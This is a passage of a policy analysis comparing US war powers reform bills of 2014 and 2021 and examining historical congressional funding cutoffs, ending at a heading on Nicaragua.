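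Kaine argued that the country should not ask troops to risk their lives before its political leaders had agreed on the mission. He called war powers his one "obsession" as a senator, and estimated that about one in three Virginians had a direct connection to the military. He and McCain drew opposite lessons from Syria. In the University of Virginia's *At. U.Va., Kaine Makes Case for New War Powers Act*, Kaine credited the debate in Congress with leading Russia to stop protecting Syria and Syria to give up its chemical weapons. On this point the bill was closer to McCain's view than to Kaine's, because a president who expected an attack on Syria to end within a week could have ordered it without consulting the committee.

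### The duty to consult

The bill strengthens parts of the National War Powers Commission's draft. It requires the president to meet the committee regularly on foreign policy and security, which the commission only encouraged. He must also allow "sufficient time for the exchange of views regarding whether to engage" in a significant armed conflict before it begins. This comes close to the House committee's 1973 standard, since a president who has already decided to fight cannot honestly discuss whether to do so. The commission's summary calls for regular consultation once fighting starts, and the bill sets a minimum of once every two months. That interval is long enough for a seven-week campaign to end before the second meeting.

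The bill keeps the commission's requirement for a classified report before a conflict. When secrecy or an emergency requires delay, both the report and the consultation may take place up to three days after the conflict begins. The annual report is due on 15 April and does not cover covert operations.

The Senate majority leader would chair the committee in odd-numbered Congresses and the Speaker of the House in even-numbered ones, with the other as vice chair. A party that controlled both houses would hold both posts, even though the seats are evenly split. The two leaders would have to introduce the resolution that starts the voting. They could also appoint as many staff "as they deem necessary", which made the permanent staff that senators had questioned in 2009 optional. Staff could see the information "considered by the Committee", which may be less than the access to all relevant intelligence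 that the commission wanted.

The bill also weakens the commission's rule that a president could not use a treaty to avoid these duties. It provides only that nothing in it changes the country's treaty obligations, which could help a president acting with allies, as Obama was in Libya.

### Exceptions without a time limit

The bill omits the commission's clause ending the seven exceptions after a week. Under section 3, a significant armed conflict "does not include any commitment" of troops for one of the listed purposes, and no other section restores the duty to consult if the operation continues. A president could therefore fight a long war without consultation or a vote by giving it an exempt purpose.

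Suppose a president had bombed militia bases in another country throughout March 2015 and described the campaign as preventing imminent attacks on American troops nearby. The commission's draft would have required him to start consulting once the bombing had lasted more than seven days, and Congress would have had to vote. Under the bill, he would not have had to consult the committee before or during the campaign or give it a classified report, and the committee's leaders would not have had to introduce a resolution. Because the bill repeals the 1973 law, he would not have had to report within 48 hours. His first required report on the campaign would have been due on 15 April 2016, more than a year after it ended. He might have discussed the campaign sooner under the general duty to consult on security matters, but that duty has no deadline.

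The omission may have been a drafting mistake. Kaine told the Senate that the act had some exceptions, such as covert operations, but would apply once an operation was expected to last more than seven days. The text has other signs of careless editing. Its definition refers to a "paragraph (2)" where it evidently means subsection (b), and one clause calls the committee "the Commission". Still, a president's lawyers would rely on the text rather than on Kaine's description.

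### Approval by law, but no date for a vote

The bill replaces the commission's concurrent resolution of approval with a joint resolution. If Congress passed it, a president who wanted the war would presumably sign it into law and so have legal authorization. This answers Fisher's 2009 objection that the commission's vote would have no legal meaning.

Members could not use the resolution to limit the war, because the bill fixes its wording and forbids amendments. In its single sentence, Congress approves the use of force for the conflict covered in the president's report of a given date. The scope of a public law would therefore depend on a classified document that the president had written for 20 members. Kaine himself had complained about broad authorizations. In an interview with Evans (2014), *5 Questions with Senator Tim Kaine on War Powers and National Defense*, he said officials believed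 the authorization passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might justify military action for another 25 to 30 years. The resolution in his bill has no end date or geographic limit of its own. Any member could propose a narrower measure, but without the expedited procedures.

The fixed wording causes another problem if the president does not file the required report, a common evasion under the 1973 law. The leaders must still introduce a resolution, but they would have no report to cite and no date to fill in.

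The chair and vice chair have 30 days from the deployment to introduce the resolution. It goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and if either has not reported it after seven days, it moves to the floor automatically. Any member can then move that the chamber take it up. This motion is not debatable, so senators cannot delay it by talking. If it passes, the chamber has at most ten hours of debate before it votes on the resolution. But the bill sets no deadline for making the motion, and a majority can defeat it, though members can then make it again.

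Kaine overstated what the bill required. He told the Senate that it required a vote in both houses, and told students at the University of Virginia that all members would have to vote within 30 days. That deadline appears in the commission's summary but not in the bill. His Richmond Times-Dispatch article, *War powers must be clarified*, was more accurate in saying that members "eventually would be asked to vote." In Lawfare's *Fence-Sitting and War Powers Reforms*, Wells Bennett thought the bill would make it harder for members to avoid taking a position. They might still change their own procedural rules to escape a vote, but he expected this to hurt them more politically than staying silent does now. That seems plausible, since they would have to vote openly against even considering a war.

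Avoiding the approval vote would also block expedited disapproval. The expedited procedures cover a joint resolution of disapproval only in a house that has already voted down the resolution of approval. If neither house takes up approval, neither can use these procedures, and if only the Senate rejects approval, the House cannot use them. The commission's draft did not restrict disapproval in this way. Even if Congress passed the 2014 bill's resolution of disapproval over a veto, the prescribed text would only state that Congress "disapproves" of the use of force, without ordering troops home or cutting off money.

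### Fisher's objection and Kaine's reply

Fisher had left the Library of Congress and joined the Constitution Project, a group that opposed the bill. In *Don't invite more presidential wars*, an article in The Hill that the Ron Paul Institute (2014) reposted on 4 May, he argued that the bill would encourage presidents to underestimate how long a war would last. Obama had predicted that the Libya operation would take days, not weeks, but it lasted seven months.

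A low estimate of the Libya operation's length would have excused Obama from consulting beforehand, but not during the months that followed, because the bill also covers any combat operation that actually lasts more than a week. It is harder to say whether Libya would have counted as combat. According to McCain, the administration had denied that American forces were in "combat operations", and the bill uses almost the same term without defining it. Kaine presented the bill's definition of the conflicts it covers as one for an age of drones and cyberattacks, but the text mentions neither.

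Fisher also feared that presidents would treat the exception for "limited acts of reprisal" as permission to strike Syria, Iran and many other countries. The bill has a clause denying that it expands presidential power, and exempting reprisals from consultation does not in itself authorize them. But his concern had become more serious since 2009, because the exception no longer ended after a week. He was less accurate in writing that the president would have complete discretion to withhold the classified report for secrecy or an emergency, since the bill allows a delay of only three days.

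Finally, he objected to the fast timetable, which he thought would encourage Congress to vote without enough information. He compared it with earlier rushes to war, including the 1964 resolution on Vietnam and the 2002 resolution on Iraq. He argued that the existing constitutional process had worked well over Syria in 2013, when opposition in Congress and among the public led the administration to choose diplomacy.

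Kaine replied in The Hill the same week with *On war powers, the case for a consistent process*. He agreed that going to war demands a full debate, but denied that the existing process reliably produced one. He reviewed four cases since 2000. Congress had passed a vague authorization in 2001. In 2002 it had voted on Iraq according to the electoral calendar, five months before the war began. Obama had acted in Libya without congressional approval. Syria came closest to what the framers intended, but only the 18 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had voted on it.

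This is a good answer to Fisher's claim that the existing process works, because Congress debated Syria only after Obama chose to ask. It does not answer Fisher's objections to the exceptions, the president's estimates or the veto. Kaine wrote that there should never again be military action without a requirement that every member of Congress vote yes or no. His bill did not meet that standard, but he said that senators from both parties were seeking suggestions to refine it.

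### The campaign against Islamic State

American aircraft began bombing Islamic State, a jihadist group, in Iraq on 8 August 2014, as Common Dreams (2014) reported that day. Obama's stated aims were limited at first. According to Roll Call's *War Powers Resolution Nags a Reluctant Congress* (2014), the mission was to protect American personnel and threatened religious minorities. On 10 September he announced wider action against the group. The table shows the bill's deadlines counted from each date.

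| Step under the bill | Counting from the first strikes | Counting from the wider mission |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 August 2014 | 10 September 2014 |
| Last day for a delayed consultation and classified report | 11 August | 13 September |
| Last day to introduce the approval resolution | 7 September | 10 October |
| Resolution leaves committee, if introduced on the last day | 14 September | 17 October |
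| Next consultation due | 8 October | 10 November |
| Last day for each house to vote | None | None |

Obama could have argued that the first mission was exempt, since protecting American personnel abroad is one of the seven exceptions. Protecting Iraqi minorities is not exempt, because the humanitarian exception covers only natural disasters. The bill has no rule for an operation with both purposes. This gap would have mattered much less under the commission's draft, since any exception would have ended after the first week. Congress would then have had to vote by 7 September according to Baker, or between 19 September and 1 October according to Fisher.

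The wider mission would have been harder to exempt, but Obama could have avoided the vote by arguing that Congress had already authorized it. He said on 10 September that he already had the authority he needed. The bill requires an approval resolution only if Congress has not already passed a "specific authorization", and it does not designate anyone to decide whether an old law qualifies. The law professor Jack Goldsmith thought the president was stretching past authorizations, according to the Wilson Center's *Congress Rising*. Even with this argument, Obama would have had to consult the committee every two months unless he also claimed an exception, because the bill treats any conflict that Congress has expressly authorized as a significant armed conflict, whatever its length.

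If no earlier law applied, the Speaker and the Senate majority leader would have had to introduce the resolution. Roll Call reported that leaders of both parties supported the president's aims but were reluctant to hold a direct vote, at least before the November elections. On either count, the resolution would have left committee before the elections. According to The Nation's *Obama’s Plan for Military Action Requires Congressional Checks and Balances*, Raúl Grijalva and Keith Ellison, who led the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted the House to vote on an authorization before its next recess. They had to ask Speaker John Boehner to schedule the vote. Under the bill, either Grijalva or Ellison could have moved to take up the resolution once it reached the floor, forcing the House at least to decide whether to debate the war.

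The 60-day limit in the 1973 law expired no later than 9 October, but the bombing continued. Obama did not prepare to send Congress a request for authorization until February 2015 (Walker 2016). By the time of the Wilson Center's account, American forces had carried out more than 3,000 strikes, and Kaine was still asking for a debate.

Bennett found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had taken no action on S. 1939 since its introduction. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, introduced the same text in the House on 8 September 2014 as H.R. 5416, the *War Powers Consultation Act of 2014*. The House sent it to the Foreign Affairs and Rules committees. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2015. Bennett suspected that members were content with rules that let them wait to see how a war turned out before they took a position. Kaine had described the same habit, and his bill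 needed the support of members who would have had to give it up. The leaders' reluctance to vote that September also fits Bennett's explanation.

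## The National Security Powers Act of 2021

Senators Chris Murphy (D-CT), Mike Lee (R-UT) and Bernie Sanders (I-VT) introduced the *National Security Powers Act of 2021* as S. 2391 on 20 July 2021. It shortens the 60-day limit to 20 days and bans spending on any military action that needs an authorization and lacks one. It has no consultation committee. The commission and the sponsors of the 2014 bill, by contrast, were willing to give up the 60-day limit in return for consultation and a vote.

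The first of the bill's three titles covers war powers. The other two apply a similar default rule to large arms sales and national emergencies. According to Senator Murphy's office, Congress would have to approve an emergency declaration within 30 days.

Title I would repeal the War Powers Resolution immediately and, after 180 days, four existing authorizations: the 1957 law on the Middle East, the Iraq laws of 1991 and 2002, and the law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Title I also adopts a position in the dispute that the commission avoided. Under section 102, the president could send forces into hostilities only with a declaration of war or a specific authorization, or to repel a sudden attack or the "concrete, specific, and immediate threat" of one. The attack must be on the United States, its territories, its forces or its citizens overseas.

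Representative Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, prepared a House version, the *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* (2021). It has the same 20-day limit and a similar spending ban, but it amends the 1973 law instead of repealing it and avoids several problems in the Senate text.

### The definition of hostilities

Under S. 2391, hostilities exist whenever American forces use "lethal or potentially lethal force" or someone uses such force against them. The definition applies even if the force is remote or intermittent, and it covers every domain, including cyberspace.

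These details address arguments that executive lawyers had made for decades. *A Giant Step Forward for War Powers Reform* (Just Security, 2021), by two former executive-branch lawyers, describes how administrations since 1975 had narrowed "hostilities" to active exchanges of fire with opposing units. Presidents of both parties had also claimed that fighting did not count if it was intermittent or exposed American troops to little danger. Under one version of this argument, the 60-day clock restarted with each new round of fire. Under the new definition, the American drone attacks in Libya in 2011 would clearly have been hostilities, as would the strikes in Pakistan that Baker and Christopher had been unable to classify.

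The bill's definition of "United States forces" also includes paramilitary personnel and contractors who work for any government agency, so it could apply to a CIA drone strike. The bill exempts covert operations only if they are meant to have exclusively non-lethal effects, whereas the 2014 bill exempted all of them.

Support for a foreign army counts only if that army is in hostilities and the support makes the United States a party to the conflict, or is more likely than not to do so. This leaves room for the kind of argument the Defense Department made about Yemen in 2018. Officials could have admitted that the Saudi-led forces were in hostilities and still denied that American help made the United States a party. The House version is stricter because advising, assisting or training a foreign force in combat is enough by itself.

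A definition this broad also applies to very small incidents. A Navy ship on patrol that shot down a single approaching drone would be in hostilities, though the captain would not need a vote first because he would be repelling a sudden attack. If the attacks continued and the ship stayed, the president would have to end the patrol within 20 days unless Congress authorized it. The bill would have settled Berman's dispute with the Reagan administration over its warships in the Persian Gulf. It would also require Congress to vote on missions that few members now regard as wars.

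### From an attack to the deadline

The Act would ordinarily require the president to obtain authorization from Congress before sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are more likely than not. He would first have to give Congress a report on matters such as the action's cost, legal authority and expected length, and the objectives that would mark its completion.

The exception for sudden attacks has its own timetable:

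- Within 48 hours of giving the order, the president must tell Congress what he has done, why he acted without a vote, and whether the fighting is over.
- Within seven days of the order, he must send the full report and request an authorization, unless he certifies that he has withdrawn the forces and does not intend to send them back.
- If Congress has not authorized the action within 20 days after the forces entered hostilities, he must withdraw them.
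- He can take up to ten more days if he certifies that the troops' safety requires it, but only to get them out.

A separate rule requires notice within 48 hours when forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country, even if nobody fires.

The exception lets the president act first if the time needed to brief Congress for a vote within 72 hours would prevent an effective defense. The wording leaves unclear whether this condition applies to an attack already under way or only to a threatened one. The House version applies a similar condition to both. Neither version lists an attack on an ally as a reason to act without a vote, and both provide that a treaty cannot serve as an authorization unless Congress has passed a law specifically saying so. If another country invaded an ally but did not attack American troops or citizens, the president would have to ask Congress before joining the fight.

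The 20 days run from the start of hostilities, so a president could not avoid the deadline by not filing a report. The Senate text weakens this slightly by requiring withdrawal if Congress does not authorize the action "in response to a request". A president's lawyers might argue that the deadline does not apply if he never makes one. That reading would reward a president for breaking the duty to ask, and a court would probably reject it. The House version omits the phrase.

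### How the spending ban works

Section 108 bars the government from spending or committing money for any action that needed advance authorization and did not get it, any emergency action that has passed its deadline, and any action that Congress has disapproved by law.

The sponsors' summaries describe a cutoff "after a specified number of days", which is accurate only for emergencies. If the president started a war that was not a response to a sudden attack or an immediate threat, the ban would apply from the first day. The president therefore could not use the 20 days to fight a war of choice, as critics say presidents can now use the 60 days under the 1973 law.

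This design avoids the problem that *Chadha* created for the 1973 law. Congress would enact the ban once, with the president's signature or over his veto. After that, funding would stop whenever an authorization was missing, without a new bill that the president could veto. The ban covers funds provided under any law, so the president could not use a general defense budget to pay for the action. No Congress can bind the next, so a later one could still override the ban by passing another law.

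Just Security gives another reason to rely on funding cutoffs. The Anti-Deficiency Act already makes it illegal for officials to spend more than Congress has provided for a purpose. An order to withdraw is addressed to the president, who may deny that it binds him, but a spending ban also affects the officials who sign contracts and approve payments, and they may be less willing to break the law on his behalf.

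But those officials would probably follow the administration's legal advice. The payments would continue for at least 20 days if its lawyers decided that a strike answered an immediate threat, and would not stop if they decided that the action was not hostilities. The definition of hostilities makes the second claim much harder to defend, but the Senate bill does not provide for anyone outside the executive branch to rule on either.

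The House version would allow either house to sue in its own name after passing a resolution to do so. A three-judge court in Washington would have to hear the case within 30 days, and any appeal would go directly to the Supreme Court. A whole house probably has a better claim to standing than the individual members whose suits judges have dismissed. But a majority would have to be willing to sue, and a short war could end before the hearing. Biden's 1995 bill would have let any member sue without a majority, but such a suit was more likely to fail on standing.

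The Senate text is weak on funding for bringing troops home. Its ten-day extension allows a safe withdrawal from an emergency action, but it has no similar allowance for an action that was unlawful from the start. The 1988 Senate plan expressly exempted withdrawal costs from its funding ban. The House's *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* (2023), a later version of McGovern's bill, exempts pay and benefits, which his August 2021 draft did not.

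### Authorizations that name an enemy and lapse

Under S. 2391, an authorization must define the mission and name every country or armed group that the president may fight. The president must get a new authorization from Congress to add an enemy, a country or an objective. Every authorization ends after two years unless Congress passes another, and a renewal must include a Congressional Budget Office estimate of past and future costs.

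Only a law introduced after the bill takes effect can meet these requirements. Section 109 also bars the president from treating a spending law as permission unless that law expressly authorizes the action and states that it is meant as a specific authorization. In 1999 the House tied on a vote to authorize the Yugoslavia campaign, and both houses then funded it. Under this bill, the funding vote would not have counted as permission, and the tied vote would have left the campaign without legal funding.

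If S. 2391 had been in force when the campaign against Islamic State began, and the 2001 and 2002 authorizations had already lapsed, Obama could have relied on the sudden-attack exception only for strikes that protected Americans. Counting from the first strikes on 8 August 2014, he would have had until 28 August to get an authorization, or until 7 September to finish withdrawing. The wider mission he announced on 10 September would have needed a vote beforehand. He could not have argued that Congress had already given permission, as he did under existing law and could have done under the Kaine-McCain bill.

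The two-year limit also changes how Congress can end a war it has approved. Opponents still need to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, probably over a veto, while the authorization is in force, but once it expires they only need to block a renewal. Just Security concedes that Congress may renew some authorizations routinely, but argues that a vote every two years would give the public a chance to hear about the war and question it.

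The Senate bill has no wind-down period, so its spending ban would apply as soon as an authorization expires. The House version allows up to six months of force for defensive purposes while the troops leave.

### The missing duty to consult

*Sanders, Murphy, Lee Introduce Sweeping, Bipartisan Legislation*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, said that the president would have to "consult congressional leaders" before using any of the powers covered by the bill. Title I does not require this. It repeals the War Powers Resolution of 1973, including the duty to consult, and in its place requires only reports, notices and an authorization.

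The reports go to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of both houses, and any member can see them on request. They must be unclassified, with a classified annex only where national security requires one. These rules meet Feingold's concern about limiting information to a small group. In 1973 the House committee had also wanted congressional leaders to have a chance to advise the president while he was still deciding, which the reports do not give them.

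The sponsors may have thought a separate duty to consult unnecessary, because a president who needs a law from Congress will have to talk to its leaders. But in an emergency, the president could act without speaking to any of them and send a written notice up to 48 hours later. Early consultation would matter most in those cases, because the president does not need their votes before acting.

The sponsors' description fits the House version better. That bill would keep the 1973 duty to consult Congress "in every possible instance" and require the president to include the leaders of both houses and four committees in each, among them the appropriations committees. The president would also have to give them all the information he relied on in deciding to use force. But these leaders and committees would not form a standing group with regular meetings or its own staff.

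### Why a president might need 60 senators

The sponsors say the bill "flips the script" on the votes that Congress needs. Under the commission's draft, opponents of a war had to find the votes to stop it. S. 2391 instead requires the president's supporters to pass an authorization, so either house can stop the action by not passing one.

The reversal goes further than the sponsors' summary suggests, because section 107 gives expedited procedures only to a joint resolution of disapproval. A committee has ten calendar days to consider the resolution, any member can move to take it up from the third day after that, and debate cannot exceed ten hours. A committee could hold an authorization indefinitely, the Speaker could decline to schedule it, and senators could block a vote by refusing to end debate. Overcoming such a filibuster normally takes 60 of the Senate's 100 members.

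The table assumes that every member votes and that the president wants the action to continue.

| | Commission's draft of 2008 | S. 2391 | House version |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Congress passes nothing | Action continues | Action must stop | Action must stop |
| Votes needed to continue without an existing authorization | None | 218 representatives and 60 senators, if opponents filibuster | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
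| Votes needed to stop it without an existing authorization | 290 representatives and 67 senators | None | None |

Under S. 2391, 41 senators, fewer than 8 percent of Congress, could end a military action by filibustering its authorization, even if every other member supported the action. The Senate authorized the Gulf War of 1991 by 52 votes to 47. If the 47 had filibustered under this bill, the president would have had no legal way to pay for the war despite majority support in both houses.

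The omission may have been an oversight. The bill's title on arms sales extends the same expedited procedures to resolutions that approve a sale, so the drafters knew how to protect an approval. Yet the omission weakens the supporters' case. They complain that the existing law requires a supermajority to stop a war, but their bill could require a Senate supermajority to permit one, even when the United States is responding to an attack.

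The fast track matters much less for disapproval. If a war required prior approval and did not get it, its funding would already have stopped. In an emergency, an inactive committee could delay the vote on disapproval for about 13 days, leaving only a week before the deadline, and the president would probably veto the resolution. The procedure would mainly help opponents of a war that Congress had already authorized. If Congress overrode a veto, section 108 would cut off funding, whereas disapproval under the Kaine-McCain bill would only have recorded an opinion.

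The House version gives authorizations their own fast track and expressly sets aside the Senate rule that permits filibusters, but its timetable can run past the deadline. Committees have ten days to act, counting only the days on which their house meets. If the president asks for an authorization on day seven, a member introduces one at once, and Congress meets five days a week, a committee could keep it until day 21, after the deadline. The 1973 law avoids this problem by counting the committees' time backward from the withdrawal date. Under McGovern's bill, supporters would have to introduce an authorization almost as soon as the fighting began, and the House would still have very little time to vote.

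### The argument for a short deadline

Supporters of the bill think the deadline would affect a president's plans long before it expired. Just Security argues that a president who knows funding will end within weeks is more likely to use only the force he needs for self-defense, and less likely to begin building up for a larger operation.

Murphy promised a "full, open and public debate" on major security decisions. Peter Meijer, a Michigan Republican who backed the House version, told Ripon Advance that letting one administration after another take over decisions on war was a "dereliction of congressional responsibility". *National Security Powers Act would restore vital division of powers* (2021), from the R Street Institute, a think tank, attributed military actions taken without Congress to the concentration of power in the executive. Support crossed party lines, as it had for the commission's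 draft, but these supporters agreed on a constitutional question that the commission had deliberately left open.

They also cited Biden, who was president by then. As a senator in 1988, he had argued that a president may use force unilaterally only in an emergency, and that a sustained use of force needs a decision by the whole government. Just Security hoped he would sign the bill.

### Constitutional and practical objections

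The constitutional objection begins with section 102, which specifies when the president may use his authority as commander in chief. Executive branch lawyers have long claimed that he can order limited military action abroad to protect national interests, even if nobody has attacked Americans. If they are right, Congress cannot remove that power by statute. Supporters of the act reply that the framers left the president only the power to use force defensively. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, gives the example of Thomas Jefferson, who sent ships to protect American commerce after the ruler of Tripoli declared war in 1801, but deferred to Congress on whether to go further.

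The spending ban is easier to defend constitutionally than the order to withdraw, because the Constitution allows the government to spend only money that Congress has provided. Critics can still argue that Congress may not use this power to control a decision that belongs to the president. That argument is fairly weak when the president wants to start a war of choice, but much stronger when an enemy has attacked the country and is still attacking on day 20. The bill recognizes the president's power to repel such an attack but would cut off the money for doing so if Congress had not voted.

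S. 2391 also drops a safeguard in the 1973 law, which suspends the deadline if an armed attack physically prevents Congress from meeting. Under the bill, the deadline would still apply after such an attack. The sponsors could add an exception for that case and give up very little.

Another risk comes from Title I's severability clause, which keeps the rest of the title in force if courts strike down one part. Courts could therefore strike down the 20-day limit and the spending ban but leave the repeal of the War Powers Resolution in place, and Congress would then have neither the new deadline nor the old one. Biden's 1995 bill protected against a similar outcome by tying the president's new powers to the limits on them.

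Nunn's complaint about a known deadline applies more strongly to 20 days than to 60, because an enemy can more easily hold out for three weeks than for two months. But the enemy would also have to guess how Congress would vote, and Congress can authorize force quickly, as both houses did three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The deadline would help an enemy most when members were already divided about the war, which is also when the sponsors most want the president to have to persuade Congress.

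Inaction is harder to defend as a way of ending a war. Fisher had argued that a legislature that ignores a request for war has refused it, and S. 2391 would give that refusal legal effect. But inaction might not reflect what the majority wants. Congressional leaders avoided a vote on fighting Islamic State before the 2014 elections, although they supported the president's aims. Under this bill, the same reluctance would have ended the campaign. The bill might instead have forced them to hold the vote, because they could no longer let the war continue while they waited to see how it turned out.

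S. 2391 does not ensure that members take a position. A senator who wants a war to end can hope that the authorization never reaches the floor, and so avoid blame for voting against it. Biden's 1995 bill handled this better, because a president who had asked for an authorization would not lose funding while Congress avoided the question. The 2021 House version instead makes it easier to force a vote. With a better timetable, it would probably meet most of this objection without weakening the cutoff.

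### Later versions

The Lobby News' *National Security Powers Act of 2021* counts four cosponsors for S. 2391, and LegiScan's *US SB2391* records that the bill died in the Foreign Relations Committee. McGovern introduced the House version, H.R. 5410, on 29 September 2021. ProPublica's *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* counts 14 Democrats and two Republicans among the House bill's cosponsors. That bill also died in committee.

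On 26 July 2023 McGovern introduced a new version of the bill, H.R. 4928, with Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. Concerned Veterans for America's *CVA supports critical national security powers reform* urged Congress to pass it. LegiScan's *US HB4928* lists no action after the bill's referral to a subcommittee on 27 July, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

John Larson, a Connecticut Democrat, revived the idea of a spending ban in a 2026 bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the War Powers Resolution* would limit federal funding for action that violates the 1973 law. FastDemocracy's *HR 9964* shows that a bill with the same official title went to the House Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees on 27 July 2026. Adding a ban to the existing law is simpler than replacing it, but unless Congress also defines "hostilities", an administration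 could avoid the ban with the same arguments that have kept the 60-day clock from starting.

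## What happened when Congress cut off war funds

A spending ban like the one Larson proposed assumes that a president who can ignore a deadline still cannot fight without money. In Talking Points Memo's *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump’s Iran War* (2026), the former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane called the power of the purse "the ultimate war power". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007) similarly found that cutoffs had been much more effective than the War Powers Resolution at carrying out Congress's wishes. Presidents obeyed several of these bans, but White House staff evaded one by raising money elsewhere.

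### How a ban binds officials

Federal officials first obligate money, for example by signing a contract, and the government pays it out later. The Antideficiency Act, which dates from 1870, forbids officials to obligate or pay out more than an appropriations law makes available. If Congress bans spending on a war, the amount available for that war is zero, so any spending on it violates the Act.

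An agency that breaks the Act must report the violation to the president and Congress. It must also discipline the officials responsible, in serious cases by suspending them without pay or dismissing them. If they acted knowingly and willfully, a court can fine them up to $5,000 and imprison them for up to two years.

No court has imposed a criminal penalty under the Act, according to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025). Agencies sometimes discipline people for very small violations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that a furloughed employee at the Consumer Product Safety Commission was suspended for three days after sending six work emails.

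Enforcement against senior officials is harder because only the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, can prosecute the violations GAO identifies. During the October 2025 government shutdown, the Pentagon paid troops with money from its research, procurement and housing accounts. President Trump had ordered the payments and his administration called them legal, so a prosecution was very unlikely. A later administration has five years to bring charges, but the Biden administration brought none over the violations that GAO alleged in the 2018–19 shutdown. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Roll Call that withholding money does not work "if the administration is willing to spend money without valid appropriations."

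The Act still seems to influence officials who expect to follow the law. The American Action Forum, a think tank, believes the mere possibility of prosecution improves compliance, and quotes a tax official who testified that "we take it very seriously".

The Justice Department, however, reads the Act narrowly. In 2007 its lawyers considered whether the Environmental Protection Agency could serve light refreshments to outside guests at its conferences. They concluded that breaking a spending ban violates the Act only if the ban is in the appropriation that supplied the money. GAO's general counsel disagreed in *Antideficiency Act* (2009), arguing that money is unavailable for a purpose if any law forbids spending it that way.

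This dispute matters for section 108 of the 2021 U.S. Senate bill because the section's spending ban would be in a separate statute. On the Justice Department's reading, officials who broke the ban would not face the Act's penalties or have to report the violation. That would remove much of the advantage that Just Security saw in a spending ban. Congress could repeat the ban in every defense appropriation, but it would have to pass it again each year.

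### Ways around a cutoff

Congress can refuse new money for a war, or it can forbid the use of any money for it. A refusal is easier to get around because the Pentagon can use other accounts. When Congress delayed extra money for Iraq and Afghanistan in late 2007, the Pentagon paid for the wars from its regular budget. The Congressional Research Service's *How Long Can the Defense Department Finance FY2008 Operations* calculated that the Army could keep operating until February and the Marine Corps until early April. A proposed transfer of $4.1 billion would have given the Army another two or three weeks. Many military operations would be over before the money ran out.

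A ban on using money appropriated under any law closes this route, but it cannot take back what the Pentagon has already bought. A ship can fire missiles it already carries, although it still needs fuel and a paid crew. A short air campaign would therefore be harder to stop this way than a long ground war, which needs constant supplies.

An old law known as the Feed and Forage authority also lets the Pentagon order clothing, food, forage, fuel, quarters, transportation and medical supplies for the current year before Congress has provided the money. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2020) limits the law's use to emergencies in which the military cannot wait for funds. According to We Are The Mighty's *The weird law that will keep your DFAC open during a shutdown*, the military used it during Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991 and after the attacks of 11 September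 2001.

Feed and Forage could keep troops fed and vehicles running, but its list does not include ammunition or pay. It is also more useful when Congress has failed to provide money than when it has forbidden the spending. One of the main 1973 bans on combat in Indochina applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as section 108 would. That wording should override Feed and Forage, which is an older law.

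### Indochina in 1973

Congress tried for three years to limit the Vietnam War through spending laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* lists the attempts. The Senate rejected the best-known proposal for a full withdrawal by 55 votes to 39 in 1970, and a later version by 55 to 42 in 1971. The first ban to become law, in January 1971, covered ground troops in Cambodia. Nixon had withdrawn them six months earlier, and he continued to bomb the country.

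American troops had left Vietnam by March 1973 under a peace agreement, but the United States kept bombing Cambodia. In June Congress passed a spending bill that banned combat in Cambodia and Laos. The final version passed 235 to 172 in the House and 81 to 11 in the Senate. Nixon vetoed it on 27 June, and the House majority was well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

Congress then offered a compromise. Nixon could continue bombing until 15 August, but the ban would also cover North and South Vietnam. From that date, no money already appropriated could go "to finance directly or indirectly combat activities" by American forces in, over or off the shores of the four countries. Congress put the ban in two spending bills, and Nixon signed both on 1 July. The House passed one by 278 to 124 and the Senate by 72 to 14, both above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The other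 provided temporary funding for the fiscal year that began that day, so a veto would have left much of the government without money.

The bombing of Cambodia stopped on 15 August. This is the clearest case of a president obeying a cutoff he had fought, although Watergate had badly weakened Nixon by then and he had won six more weeks of bombing. The ban also made it much harder for him to keep his November 1972 promise to South Vietnam's president of "swift and severe retaliatory action" if the North broke the coming peace agreement. Talking Points Memo goes too far in crediting Congress's spending power with ending American involvement in the Vietnam War, since the troops had already left.

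A law signed on 18 October 1973 also covered all future appropriations, banning spending on hostilities in the four countries unless Congress specifically authorized them. This is probably the closest precedent for the 2021 bill's ban, because it remained in force without another vote and applied to fighting that had not yet begun. When North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975, the United States did not resume bombing. The ban may have contributed to this, but Nixon had resigned by then and few members of Congress supported going back to war.

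The ban did not stop a smaller operation the following month, when President Ford sent marines and aircraft into combat in Cambodia to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*. The October 1973 law had no exception for rescues, and Congress had not authorized the operation, but no official faced a penalty. A court case could hardly have stopped Ford, since the fighting was over within days.

### Somalia in 1994

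Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, on 3 and 4 October 1993. On 7 October President Clinton announced that American forces would leave by 31 March 1994. Senator Byrd, who had led the 1988 plan for a consulting group, then proposed to put that date into the annual defense appropriation. The Senate adopted his amendment 76 to 23 and the final bill 88 to 9. The House approved the final bill by voice vote, and Clinton signed it on 11 November.

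Under Byrd's amendment, the Pentagon could pay for operations in Somalia "only through March 31, 1994". Clinton could extend the date only by requesting and getting authorization from Congress. The amendment also allowed noncombat advisers to the United Nations commander to stay, along with a small force to protect American diplomats and citizens. These exceptions let the main force leave without leaving the remaining Americans unprotected.

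The main force left before the deadline. But Clinton had chosen the date himself, so the case is weak evidence that a cutoff can make an unwilling president withdraw. The law did prevent him from changing his mind and extending the mission on his own authority.

### Nicaragua and the money from outside

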